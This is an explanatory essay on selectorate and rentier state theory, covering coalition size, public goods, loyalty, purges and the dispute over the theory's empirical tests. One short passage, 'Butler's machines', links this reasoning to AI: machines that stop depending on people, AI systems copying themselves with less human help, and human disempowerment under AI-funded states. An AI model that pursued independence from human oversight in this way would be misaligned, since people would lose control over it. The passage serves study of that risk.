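# Selectorate theory, rentier states and rulers who no longer need citizens

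## What does it mean for a ruler to need citizens?

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar incomes from oil and other natural resources between 1995 and 2014, slightly above 8,000 dollars per inhabitant according to *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023). Oman's government built up schools and clinics, and child mortality there fell at one of the fastest rates in the world. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small entourage kept the wealth and most people stayed in abject poverty.

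Political scientists have two well-known theories about differences of this kind. Selectorate theory concerns how many supporters a ruler needs to stay in office. A ruler who depends on many people has to look after them. Rentier state theory concerns where the government's money comes from, especially what changes when it comes from oil instead of taxpayers. Both theories assume that rulers treat people well to the extent that they need them. But "need" can mean several things, and a ruler who no longer needs people in one way may still need them in another.

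### Four kinds of dependence

Rulers have needed revenue, labour, armed service and administration, and acquiescence.

The most familiar thing a ruler needs from citizens is revenue. A government taxes people or borrows from them, and uses the money to pay for everything else. Rulers also need labour. Peasants who owe the king a set number of days' work on the roads supply it directly, while wage earners supply it indirectly, because the government taxes what they produce.

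Armed service and administration includes everyone who carries out a ruler's orders, from soldiers and police to tax collectors, judges and clerks. For most of European history rulers could not hire enough of them. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, points out that no monarch of a state larger than a small city-state could govern with his own armed force alone, or afford a staff large enough to reach ordinary subjects. Before the French Revolution every European government therefore relied on local magnates (lords, justices of the peace, the Prussian landowners called junkers), who might side with a rebellion.

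Acquiescence is a little different, because people supply it mostly by not doing something. They do not revolt, they broadly obey, and where elections count they vote for the ruler or at least do not vote him out. A ruler can need this from people who give him nothing else, since a man who has no job, pays no tax and serves in no army can still join an uprising.

A ruler can have one of these needs without the others. Tilly notes that until the sixteenth century the English expected their kings to live off royal property and to levy taxes only for war. In peacetime an English king needed little money from his subjects, but he could not fight a war unless some of the great lords brought their own armed men. The Tudors reduced the crown's need for the lords' soldiers by breaking up their private armies and razing their fortresses. The crown came to need taxpayers' money more in the 1530s, when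 Henry VIII's government began to levy taxes for purposes other than war.

A ruler with enough oil can do without most citizens' taxes and work. Oil fields require capital and engineers, which foreign companies can supply, but few other workers. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up the large majority of the workforce. The ruler still needs guards who will not turn on him and a population that will not revolt.

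Foreign patrons can also remove a ruler's need to bargain with citizens for the means of war. On Tilly's account, this happened in many states that became independent in the twentieth century, which got their weapons and military training from a great power. Their rulers were still insecure, because the army overshadowed every other organisation in the country and its officers had strong reasons to seize the state for themselves. A ruler who needs taxpayers less because of foreign military aid therefore depends more on his senior officers.

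Few rulers, if any, have been free of all four needs at once. Even those with almost unlimited money have had to find people willing to bear arms for them.

A ruler may need people and still treat them badly. Slave owners, for example, depended completely on the work of slaves. People benefit from a ruler's need when they can withhold what he wants and forcing them would cost him more than paying them. *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States* predicts that, in early states, rulers who depend strongly on taxpayers for revenue, including labour, will have to strike bargains, provide more for everyone and accept limits on their power. Where taxpayers have few resources to bargain with, it predicts that rulers will dominate them by coercion.

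### Rents, goods, repression and co-optation

A resource rent is income from a resource above the cost of extracting it. If a barrel of oil costs 20 dollars to extract, including a normal return to whoever paid for the well, and sells for 70 dollars, the rent is 50 dollars. Whoever controls the well can collect that 50 dollars without anyone at home having to work harder. A rentier state gets much of its revenue from rents, usually from foreign buyers, and little from taxing its own people.

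A ruler can spend money on public goods or on private ones. A public good benefits everyone, as clean water and the rule of law do. Economists use a stricter definition, which requires that nobody can be excluded and that one person's use leaves no less for others. A school with forty desks doesn't qualify because each pupil takes up a desk. Empirical studies of governments usually relax this definition and count schools and clinics, and Eibl and Hertog use "welfare provision" and "public goods provision" interchangeably. A private good goes only to the ruler's supporters, and might be cash, a post in the customs service or an import licence. A ruler can target private goods at exactly the people he needs, whereas public goods also reach his opponents.

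Repression means killing, torture, disappearance, political imprisonment and similar coercion by the state. Mass co-optation means buying the acquiescence of the whole population with welfare, jobs or subsidies. Rulers use both to prevent revolt. Eibl and Hertog observe that repression can fail, because the security forces may defect or the conflict may escalate until the ruler loses office. Co-optation uses money that the ruler could have spent elsewhere or kept. Repression also reduces the number of people the ruler needs but leaves him heavily dependent on those who carry it out.

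Co-optation can look just like benevolence from outside. A sultan may build a clinic to stop villagers from joining the rebels or out of kindness, and it treats the same illnesses either way. His motive might become clear only after the rebels have gone, when he no longer needs the clinic to keep villagers from joining them.

### Taxes and war

Much of the argument that taxation gives ordinary people leverage over their rulers goes back to the political scientist Margaret Levi. She argues that taxation rests largely on "quasi-voluntary compliance". People have a choice because no state catches everyone who doesn't pay, and most choose to pay. The choice is only quasi-voluntary because the state can punish those it catches. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, grant that a government can rule by coercion alone, but it then has to spend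 enormous sums on watching people, rewarding the obedient and punishing the rest. Taxing people who pay willingly costs less, so a government that depends on taxes has a reason to maintain their willingness.

According to Levi and colleagues, people's willingness to pay taxes depends on whether they trust the government to deliver what it promises and whether they think its procedures are fair. Fear of being caught has some effect, but the belief that the state will catch and punish other evaders has more. In Australia in the 1970s, workers who had tax withheld from their pay protested against a system that let the well-off easily evade theirs. Britain introduced its first income tax only after citizens had come to believe that the money would go to the treasury rather than into private pockets.

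Levi and colleagues tested part of the argument with a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. Respondents who saw their government as trustworthy and fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. The survey measured attitudes and did not check who actually paid their taxes. People who are inclined to obey may also think better of their government for that reason. The pattern still fits Levi's argument. But willing obedience does not prove that a government is good, since governments have often used it for morally dubious ends, as Levi and colleagues note.

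Levi explains why people pay, while Tilly argues that rulers came to ask for so much because of war. In his idealised sequence, a lord fights his neighbours and wins control of a territory. To go on fighting, he needs men, food, transport and money, and he has to get them from its population. That takes tax collectors, police, courts and account keepers, and a good deal of borrowing. In France, Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris in 1522. The royal debt had reached 300 million francs by 1595 and about 3 billion, or some eighteen years of royal revenue, by the death of Louis XIV in 1715.

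People resisted these demands, and where they resisted vigorously, the authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. These concessions remained in place after the disputes ended. European rulers became vulnerable to courts, assemblies, lenders who could refuse credit, and subjects who could refuse their services and expertise.

Tilly compares early states to protection rackets, which sell protection from dangers they partly create. He also warns that the essay contains "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is best read as a careful statement of a mechanism, with illustrations. Some of the illustrations count against an optimistic reading. Popular resistance achieved much more when part of the ruling class joined in. The English Revolution of 1640 affected political institutions far more than any Tudor rebellion had, because gentry mobilised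 against Charles I. Brandenburg-Prussia needed its people a great deal, since a small population had to support an army that could match those of larger neighbours, but the effort produced an immense bureaucracy and militarised much of German social life.

Levi and Tilly also disagree, at least in emphasis, about whose consent a ruler needs. Levi and colleagues look to the beliefs of ordinary citizens. Tilly prefers the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's view that a ruler's authority depends mainly on whether other power-holders will back his decisions, and rather little on the assent of the governed. If Stinchcombe is right, a king may need one banker or general more than he needs ten thousand farmers, and how the farmers fare will depend on whether the people he needs include anyone like them.

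### Incentives and character

The claim that rulers turn bad when they no longer need their people can be about incentives or about character. If it is about incentives, treating people well no longer benefits the ruler, who does less of it despite having the same wishes as before. If it is about character, the idea is roughly that a person who needs nobody becomes callous. Both could be true, but selectorate theory and rentier state theory rest on the claim about incentives.

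Tilly borrows an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane that explains what rulers want without referring to their character. Suppose a prince can hold off enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds, and can extract 75 million from them in taxes. Lane calls the remaining 25 million tribute. Citizens who owned the government would want the tribute to be as small as possible, because they pay it. A monarch who keeps the tribute would want it to be as large as possible, even if he were no greedier than the citizens. Officials who owned the government would want high costs as well as high tribute, because the costs include their own wages.

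Eibl and Hertog reason about oil states in the same way. They assume that ruling elites want above all to stay in power, and to enrich themselves as far as that allows. They argue that the same motives can produce either kleptocrats or rulers who build hospitals, depending on the threats they face.

Rulers don't have to calculate for incentives to affect them. Tilly says the Europeans who fought, taxed and borrowed did not intend to create national states and mostly did not foresee them. But before the twentieth century, any state that put little effort into war was likely to disappear, so the rulers who remained were those whose habits suited their circumstances, whatever their intentions.

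The claim about incentives is also more modest, because it allows for a ruler who needs nobody and is kind anyway. But his kindness depends only on him. His successor may not share it, and a rival who spends nothing on people he does not need will have more left to spend on soldiers. If incentives are the problem, choosing a better ruler helps only while that ruler lasts, whereas it would be a full remedy if the problem were only character.

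### Butler's machines

The English writer Samuel Butler raised the same question about machines in 1863, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He imagined a time when machines would rule the earth, and thought it reasonable to suppose that they "will treat us kindly", as a farmer treats his livestock, because they would depend on people to build, feed and repair them. But they would depend entirely on people only until they could reproduce themselves, and the letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. In his later novel *Erewhon*, Butler introduced the hopeful half of the argument with the words "Herein lies our danger" and gave it to people who were ready to accept machine rule. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, take Butler's remark as their epigraph and use a mathematical model of natural selection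 to ask what becomes of it as AI systems learn to maintain and copy themselves with less human help. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to human institutions. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they run on human labour and thought, and that a state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens representation. The rulers of such a state might still be human, and machines would have replaced only the people those rulers used to need.

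## Why would the size of a ruler's coalition affect public goods?

Tilly, following Stinchcombe, held that a ruler's authority depends mainly on whether other power-holders will back him. In selectorate theory, the number of people whose backing he needs largely determines how he treats everyone else. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow and colleagues set out the core of the model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002). *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and Morrow, gave the theory its standard form.

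### Players and moves

The selectorate (S) is everyone with some formal or practical say in who rules. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. S and W also stand for the sizes of these groups. According to *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a set of lecture slides on the theory, a democracy's selectorate is its adult citizens and its winning coalition is a majority or plurality of voters. In a one-party state, the two groups might be the party's members and its central committee. In a junta, they might be the officer corps and a few critical generals and colonels.

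Each round of the game begins with a budget, R. The leader names her coalition and announces how much she will spend on public goods and how much on private goods for its members. She keeps whatever is left. A challenger then names his own coalition, which must include at least one member of hers, and makes a rival offer. The members of the selectorate choose between the two, and the winner carries out the promised spending.

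The leader wants above all to stay in office, and after that to keep as much of the budget as she can. She loses office only if fewer than W members of her own coalition stay with her and at least W members of the challenger's coalition choose him. She normally has no reason to pay more than W people, so a single defection can be enough to bring her down.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors assume that every supporter counts equally and wants the same things, which leaves out Stinchcombe's general who is worth ten thousand farmers. In their theory, supporters differ only in affinity, a leader's personal liking for some people over others, which could come from shared ethnicity, old friendship or ideology.

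### Cash or clean water

Suppose a clean water supply costs 40 and is worth 1 to each person in the country. If a leader with 5 supporters divided the 40 among them instead, each would get 8, so they would prefer the cash. With 100 supporters, each would get only 0.4, so they would prefer the water. Their preference changes when the number of supporters, W, reaches 40, because each share of the cash is then worth 1, the same as the water.

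People outside the coalition get the water too, but the leader ignores their benefit when deciding whether to provide it. In a country of a million people, the water is worth a million in total and costs 40, but a leader with 39 supporters still doesn't provide it, because it is worth only 39 to them.

In the full model, leaders provide a mixture of private and public goods rather than switching suddenly from one to the other, because people value each extra unit of any good a little less than the one before. Giving every supporter one more unit of private goods costs W, the size of the coalition. A larger coalition therefore makes private goods more expensive, and leaders buy fewer of them relative to public goods.

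Real policies usually mix public and private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Bates's work on farm policy in Africa. Many governments there made farmers sell to a state marketing board, usually below the world price, and then handed out cheap loans, fertiliser, seed and irrigation. A higher crop price would have helped every farmer, but the government could choose which farmers received the subsidies.

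### The price of loyalty

The water example is about how a leader divides a given sum. The amount she needs depends on what a rival can offer her supporters.

Leave public goods aside for a moment. The challenger can promise to spend the entire budget, which would give each member of his coalition R/W. But he can't bind himself to keep the people who helped him into office. In the simplest version of the model, which lasts one period, everyone in the selectorate has the same chance, W/S, of ending up in his coalition. A defector therefore expects

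(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S.

The leader's current supporters are sure of their places in her coalition, so she can keep them by paying each one R/S or slightly more. That costs her W × R/S and leaves her with R(1 − W/S).

Under the loyalty norm, coalition members tend to stay with a ruler when the coalition (W) is small relative to the selectorate (S). They stay because a successor could easily replace them, and the ruler can pay them little for the same reason. Suppose the budget is 100 and the selectorate has 1,000 members. A defector can expect 0.1, so the ruler has to pay each supporter only 0.1. A ruler with 5 supporters spends 0.5 and keeps 99.5, while a ruler with 500 spends 50 and keeps 50.

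The formula changes once a rival can usefully promise public goods. In the slides' version, this happens when the public good costs less than S, as water does here at 40. A defector can believe a promise of water because he would get it whether or not the new ruler kept him on. The challenger's best offer is now the water, worth 1, plus a small chance at the remaining 60, worth 60/1,000. The leader has to match this total of 1.06 in whichever way is cheaper.

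| Selectorate | Coalition | Each supporter gets | Everyone else gets | The leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 2.20 in cash | nothing | 89.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.06 in cash | nothing | 94.7 |
| 1,000 | 500 | water worth 1, and 0.06 in cash | water worth 1 | 30.0 |

The top row resembles a royal court or a junta, the middle row a one-party state and the bottom row a democracy. The selectorate grows twentyfold from the top row to the middle one, as it might if a junta gave everybody a vote in rigged elections. Supporters lose about half their pay, outsiders gain nothing and the leader gets richer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that leaders like autocracy with universal suffrage best.

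Leopold II depended on a larger coalition in Belgium than in the Congo. He was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, and for much of that time he also ruled the Congo as a personal possession. In Belgium he depended on a parliament and a growing electorate, and during his reign the country widened suffrage, limited child labour and introduced compensation for injured workers. In the Congo he depended on a mercenary force, which used terror to force people to harvest rubber, and millions died. Because the same man ruled both places, the difference can be explained by coalition size but not by his character. Racism, distance and the fact that few Belgians saw what happened in the Congo might also explain it.

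### When the game repeats

The one-period version exaggerates the defector's risk, since a challenger would surely make at least one payment to the people who put him in power. In the full model, the game goes on indefinitely and the challenger does pay his helpers in the first round, when he can spend the whole budget on them. He then learns whom he likes best and rebuilds his coalition from those people, so a defector gets one windfall and then a W/S chance of staying in the coalition.

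How this compares with staying loyal depends on how much people care about the future. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight they put on the next round relative to the present one. If supporters care only about cash, the leader has to spend

m = R(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

in each round. With the earlier budget and selectorate, and δ at 0.5, a leader with 5 supporters keeps about 50 and one with 500 keeps about 33. At 0.9 they keep about 90 and 82. The leader with the small coalition still keeps more, but the gap is much narrower than 99.5 against 50.

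Patience helps the leader because her advantage lies in the future. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that this differs from much of the work on cooperation, in which patient people usually do better.

In the repeated model, a coalition's size also affects whether its members want it to grow. New members reduce everyone's share of private goods, but they also weaken the loyalty norm, which makes the leader spend more. In a small coalition the first effect is stronger, so the leader and the members both want to keep it small. Past a certain size the second effect is stronger, and the members begin to want further expansion while the leader still does not. People outside the coalition always prefer a larger one in this part of the model, because they receive only public goods.

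This holds only while W is no more than about half of S. Above that, the leader can survive by denying a challenger enough supporters. If a challenger needs 900 people out of 1,000, the leader is safe with 101. As the requirement rises, she has to please fewer people and provides fewer public goods. Requiring near-unanimity to remove a leader therefore has much the same effect as a small coalition.

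### What the leader does with the surplus

In the equations, the leader simply prefers a larger surplus to a smaller one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest two main uses for it: she can steal it, or save it for a crisis in which her supporters demand more to stay loyal. At a 2022 Harvard event, transcribed in Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita said that leaders might spend the money on pet projects or civic-minded ones, or put it in a Swiss bank account.

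The leader in the middle row of the table keeps 94.7, so she could pay for the water herself and still have 54.7 left. But no one whose support she needs will make her do it.

The theory therefore identifies what rulers must do to stay in office, but is less definite about what they will do beyond that. In the example, a leader with 500 supporters has to provide the water or lose office, whatever her character. A leader with 5 can keep the spare money for herself or spend it on the public, though spending it leaves her with less in reserve against a rival. Small-coalition governments should then differ more from one another than large-coalition governments do, and Bueno de Mesquita said at the same event that their economic growth does vary much more.

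### Revolt

In the model so far, only members of the selectorate can remove the leader. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2008) adds a revolutionary, who appeals to people outside the coalition by promising them a more democratic system.

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, public goods also raise tax revenue, because healthy and informed people produce more. This gives even a ruler with hardly any coalition a reason to provide some. In their numerical example, such a ruler would provide about 190 units, because up to that point each unit brings in more tax than it costs. This motive comes from the ruler's need for productive taxpayers and doesn't depend on who keeps her in office.

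The other effect endangers the ruler. Freedom of assembly, a free press and open government benefit everybody, but they also help people organise a revolt. These freedoms make a revolt more likely to succeed, though people most want to revolt where public goods are scarce.

The danger of revolt is therefore greatest for rulers with mid-sized coalitions. In the example, which has 10,000 inhabitants, a ruler with fewer than 39 supporters is safe because people can't organise, and one with more than 662 is safe because the people are content. A ruler in between has to either cut public goods to the level that goes with a coalition of 39 or raise them to the level that goes with one of 662.

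Cutting public goods makes revolt harder. It also makes the coalition more loyal, because more of its rewards are then private and a member who loses his place loses more. But cutting them shrinks the economy, and it becomes expensive when the ruler must pay many supporters in cash. In the example, the ruler cuts public goods if her coalition has up to 494 members and expands them if it is larger. Income that needs little work from citizens, such as oil revenue, makes a ruler more likely to cut.

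So the same threat of revolt can make a country freer or more repressive. The exact numbers depend on the functions that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith chose and have no meaning outside the example. The pattern seems more robust, because it depends only on freedom making revolt easier and good government making it less attractive.

A ruler can go further than banning meetings and use violence, but only if someone is willing to carry it out. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) adds this decision to the model. When the masses rebel, members of the coalition can suppress the revolt and keep the leader, suppress it and replace her, or stand aside. Their choice depends partly on whether they expect to keep their places in the coalition.

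That expectation changes over a leader's time in office. In the original model, she learns at once which supporters she likes. In the version by Melnick and his co-authors, she learns this slowly, because her supporters flatter her and she reassures all of them until she drops one. Fidel Castro appointed 21 ministers in 1959. Two were out by the end of that year, and he replaced four more in 1960. Supporters who survive such reshuffles grow more confident and have more to defend. They need less from the leader to stay loyal and are more willing to suppress a revolt, so she can provide fewer public goods and freedoms. Melnick and his co-authors stress that coalition size still matters more than time in office.

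Members of the selectorate just outside the coalition often have the strongest motive to replace a ruler, because they stand to gain the coalition's private goods. Those goods are worth most when the coalition is small, so that is when a ruler has the most reason to frighten these outsiders and her supporters have the most reason to help her.

### Public goods or club goods?

Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the theory's best-known prediction depends on a few peculiar modelling choices that the theory's core assumptions don't justify. Using simpler models built on those assumptions, they find that leaders of more inclusive governments won't necessarily rely on public goods to stay in office. Such leaders may be more likely to provide club goods, which many people share but others can be kept from using, such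 as a swimming pool for members.

The water example shows why this is a serious problem. When W is above 40, the leader builds the water supply because of what it is worth to her supporters, and she would be just as willing to build it if the pipes reached only their districts.

Suppose the 500 supporters live in one half of the country and the other 500 people live in the other half, and that piping water to one half costs only 20. The leader still has to match an offer of 1.06. She can do so by spending 20 on pipes and 30 on cash payments, which leaves her with 50 instead of 30. Her supporters are as well off as before, but the other 500 people no longer get water.

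A large coalition gives a leader a reason to provide goods that many people can share, because paying every member in cash would cost too much. Those goods may also reach people whose support she doesn't need, depending on whether she can exclude them and how much money that would save.

A leader can't always limit benefits to her supporters. Clean air and the eradication of smallpox, for example, benefit her opponents too. A secret ballot also makes exclusion harder, since a leader who doesn't know who voted for her has to target whole districts or professions, and will reach many opponents as well. If her supporters are scattered through every town, serving them separately may cost more than serving everyone. But where supporters live together or share an ethnicity, she can often direct roads, schools and clinics to them.

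The theory survives this objection in a weaker form. Arena and Nicoletti keep the size of the winning coalition at the centre of their revised version, and the comparison between cash and shared goods still holds. But it no longer follows that people outside the coalition will benefit. They benefit when their interests are hard to separate from those of the people inside, an additional condition that W doesn't measure.

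### When insiders are not safe

In the original model, the loyalty norm also depends on the assumption that the leader's supporters know she will keep them for good. This is questionable, because the inner circles of Stalin, Mao and Idi Amin had no such assurance.

Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, considers the case where insiders are as unsure of their places under the present leader as under a new one. The leader then loses her whole advantage. In the cash-only version with 5 supporters, she keeps 99.5 if they feel safe, but nothing if they think she is as likely to drop them as a challenger would be, because she then has to match his full offer.

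Zeilberger calculates this for the 2008 model, with 10,000 people, all of them in the selectorate, and a coalition of 300. When supporters feel safe under the incumbent, she provides about 352 units of public goods and 43 units of private goods per supporter, and keeps 20,780, a fifth of her revenue. When they feel equally unsafe under the incumbent and the challenger, she provides 602 units of public goods and 52 units of private goods per supporter, and keeps nothing.

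Public goods rise with the size of the coalition in both versions of the theory, but the large surplus now comes from the insiders' confidence as well as from their small number. The difference between the two versions shrinks as the coalition grows, because members of a large coalition get so much of their benefit from public goods that losing their place matters less.

A purge could therefore benefit the public, since a ruler who frightens her inner circle would have to spend more to keep its support. Zeilberger acknowledges that although corruption was rife in purge-prone dictatorships, as the model would predict, Stalin and Amin are not remembered for providing public goods. One explanation she offers is that these rulers had weakened every possible challenger, so their supporters had no better alternative. She also calls complete insecurity on both sides an extreme assumption. Any time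 in office reveals something about a ruler, and most inner circles probably fall somewhere between the two versions of the model.

Purges also make it hard to say who belongs to the coalition. On 22 July 1979, six days after he became president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein called the country's leading figures to a meeting and had it filmed. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, he announced a plot, almost certainly invented, and read out the names of 68 supposed members one at a time. Guards escorted out those who were reluctant to leave, and the men who remained cheered. Of the 68 accused, 22 were later executed.

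Members of a coalition would normally resist such a purge because any of them could be a victim, so a ruler has to carry it out before they can act. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an assessment of the theory for autocracies, questions how useful the ideas of selectorate and winning coalition are where no effective formal rules govern how power changes hands. That morning, most of the 68 would presumably have counted themselves among Saddam's essential supporters, and an outside researcher trying to measure W would have counted them too.

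## Do rulers with larger coalitions provide more public goods in practice?

To test their theory in *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors had to estimate the size of every government's coalition. It is hard to say who belonged to even one coalition, such as Saddam Hussein's, so they could not count supporters. Instead, they scored countries on features that ought to go with a large coalition.

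### A score from 0 to 1

Most of the data used to measure coalition size (W) and selectorate size (S) came from Polity, a project that rates how democratic governments are. *Selectorate Theory in Hybrid Regimes* (Wong, 2017) describes the scoring. A country's W is the sum of a quarter of a point for each condition it meets: it has a civilian government, there is some competition to become its leader, people can enter that competition through regular elections, and parties compete and power changes hands. Its S depends only on whether it has an elected legislature, an unelected one or none.

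A democracy of 300,000 people and a democracy of 300 million can have the same W score, even though in the model cash payments become more expensive as the number of supporters grows. A civilian government with no legislature scores higher on W than on S, which makes no sense if the coalition is part of the selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors themselves called the measures "crude and primitive", but thought them good enough to show whether the broad pattern existed.

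They used these scores to test the theory on more than 30 public and private goods, and nearly all the results matched its predictions. Moving from the smallest coalition to the largest was associated with a fall of 20 to 40 per cent in adult illiteracy and nearly 13.5 more years of life expectancy. Countries with larger coalitions also had higher government spending, faster growth and more civil liberties.

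W may just be democracy under another name. Its correlation with the usual democracy scores is about 0.8, which is unsurprising given how W is constructed. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors therefore ran further tests meant to control for democracy and income. They reported that W predicted the outcomes more consistently than the aspects of democracy it doesn't capture. If this claim, the book's boldest empirical one, is right, democracies treat people better mainly because their leaders have to please more people.

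### How the tests went wrong

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that these tests had not really controlled for democracy.

The usual method is to put W and the democracy score into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors instead residualized the democracy score. They first predicted each country's score from W and S, then replaced the score in the main regression with the residual, the part that the prediction had missed.

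A little algebra shows the problem. Leave S aside, and suppose that an outcome y depends on W and on democracy, D:

y = a + bW + cD.

Suppose also that D tends to rise with W, and let V be the residual, which is unrelated to W:

D = gW + V.

Putting the second equation into the first gives

y = a + (b + cg)W + cV.

A regression of y on W and V therefore gives b + cg as the effect of W, when the true effect is b. The extra cg is the effect of democracy. Leaving democracy out of the regression would give exactly the same wrong estimate for W.

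In a longer version from 2006, Clarke and Stone trace the error to the overlap between W and democracy. The two are correlated, so either could explain some of the same differences between countries. An ordinary regression assigns this shared variation to neither variable, while residualizing assigns all of it to W and also makes the estimate look more precise.

The book's result on national savings shows how large the error could be. The original estimate for W was 12.64, which suggested that countries with large coalitions save much more. But Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors had residualized income too, and richer countries both save more and tend to have larger coalitions. Clarke and Stone calculated that residualizing income had raised the estimate by 23.04, while residualizing democracy had lowered it by 7.82. Without these two errors, the estimate is −2.58, statistically indistinguishable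 from zero.

The results for government spending were worse for the theory. Moving from the smallest coalition to the largest raised spending by 2.3 per cent of GDP in the original test, but lowered it by 4.5 per cent of GDP in the corrected test. The decrease was statistically significant.

Clarke and Stone reran the tests in the book's two central empirical chapters. Of 70 estimates for W and W/S, 28 were no longer significant and 5 were significant in the opposite direction. Residualizing had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. The effect on illiteracy had been about three times too large and the effect on life expectancy more than four times too large, so the 13.5 extra years shrink to less than 3.5.

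The other 37 estimates held up, though most shrank. They include those for immunisation, birth weight, the number of doctors and girls' secondary schooling. The effect on water supply, the example in the last section, shrank by at least 95 per cent. The results on growth and civil liberties, which the book presented as some of its best evidence, did not hold up either.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors had defended residualizing in private correspondence, arguing that democracy is itself a result of W. If so, b + cg might be a fair estimate of W's total effect, including the part that comes from making a country more democratic. But the book had claimed to find an effect independent of democracy, and b + cg would not measure that.

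### The reply

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of residualizing but not the conclusion that W fails to predict public goods. They ran new tests without residuals, controlling for the elements of democracy that are not part of W. W had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it also explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy.

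Clarke and Stone clearly have the stronger argument about the book. Its tests did not support its claims, and many of its estimated effects were far too large. The number of significant results in new tests doesn't support the book's estimate of 13.5 years.

On the question of what to control for, Morrow and colleagues seem to me to have the better case.

W and the Polity score share some components, so controlling for the whole score makes for an odd comparison. It tests whether, among equally democratic countries, those that get their points from the shared components provide more public goods than those that get them from the others. It makes more sense to compare W with the Polity components it leaves out.

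The 28 results out of 31 can't show why the components of W matter. Contested elections may improve schools because the leader needs more supporters, because voters remove incompetent leaders, or because an opposition has reasons to publicise failures. Each of these explanations would produce the same results.

Clarke and Stone had also tried a different measure of W/S, taken from the political scientist G. Bingham Powell. It gave 2 significant results in favour of the theory, 10 against and 17 that were not significant. These results are weaker evidence against the theory than they look, because Powell's book is about elections in democracies, whose coalitions differ much less from one another than from those of dictatorships.

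### China and Vietnam

The measure relies heavily on elections, so it should be least useful where elections don't decide anything. Hanson and Gallagher (2012), in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, argue that it fails in some of the most important cases of the last century. Under Mao, China had a planned economy largely closed to foreign trade. After 1978 Deng Xiaoping opened it to markets and foreign investors, and Vietnam's Communist Party made similar changes after 1986. Hanson and Gallagher find no evidence that W or S, as the 2003 book measured them, changed in a way that could explain either shift.

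On their account, the change was in who belonged to the elite. Deng's reformers let provinces and state firms keep more of what they earned, which gave provincial officials a stake in reform, and these officials gained influence in the party's Central Committee. The party also began to judge local officials by growth and foreign investment. In Vietnam, reformist leaders divided provinces in a way that put more reformers on the Central Committee. The original model cannot represent any of this because it assumes that all supporters want the same things.

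Hanson and Gallagher also reject the assumption that public services and political freedom rise and fall together. In the revolt model of 2008, a ruler has to increase both or reduce both. But after Chinese state firms laid off more than 30 million people between 1997 and 2001, the government expanded income support, and often paid striking workers the wages and pensions they were owed while imprisoning the strike leaders.

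The objection has limits. Hanson and Gallagher assume, without measuring, that the coalitions in their cases were of similar size, so they can't rule out a change in coalition size that the old scores missed. Under selectorate theory, small-coalition governments should also vary a lot, so a few that built schools and grew fast don't refute a claim about averages. But the theory can't distinguish Deng's rule from Mao's, so it leaves out much of what mattered to the people they ruled.

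Hanson and Gallagher add that rulers need institutions capable of delivering benefits. In *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons*, Cao and Ward (2014) modify selectorate theory to include a similar consideration and apply it to environmental public goods. Capacity and time horizons might both matter for these goods. A leader with millions of supporters may want cleaner air for them, but she needs inspectors whom factories can't bribe. She also bears the burden now and may be out of office before the air improves.

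### Newer measures

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, replaced the old score with one based on V-Dem, a project that collects detailed ratings of political institutions from thousands of country experts. They compared it with eight common measures of regime type on 30 measures of what governments provide. The new indicator generally fitted the data better, both across all countries and within democracies and non-democracies separately. This partly answers the complaint that W is useless for comparing autocracies, but a better statistical fit does not show that their causal explanation is right.

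Melnick and colleagues used the new indicator to study how leaders change over time in 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. They compared each country with itself in other years, so lasting differences such as geography or colonial history can't explain the results. They report that a rise in the coalition score from 0.4 to 0.8, roughly from the 25th to the 70th percentile, goes with an increase in public goods of about two-fifths of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely countries and years differ). The share of private goods falls by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and freedom of assembly rises by 1.2 standard deviations.

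The first of these results bears on Arena and Nicoletti's objection that leaders with large coalitions might provide club goods instead of public ones. Melnick and colleagues measured public goods by how equally people of different political groups can use public services. A government that piped water only to its supporters' districts would score badly, so larger coalitions do seem to be associated with less exclusion. But a government that offers very little to everybody can score well on this measure.

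The result on freedom of assembly is weaker evidence than it looks. Hanson and Gallagher object that counting political rights as a public good makes the theory circular, since a country where many people help choose the ruler must already allow considerable political freedom. Melnick and colleagues also got similar results when they used Polity's democracy score instead of the coalition indicator, so their data support the claim that more accountable governments provide more public goods but don't show that coalition size is the reason.

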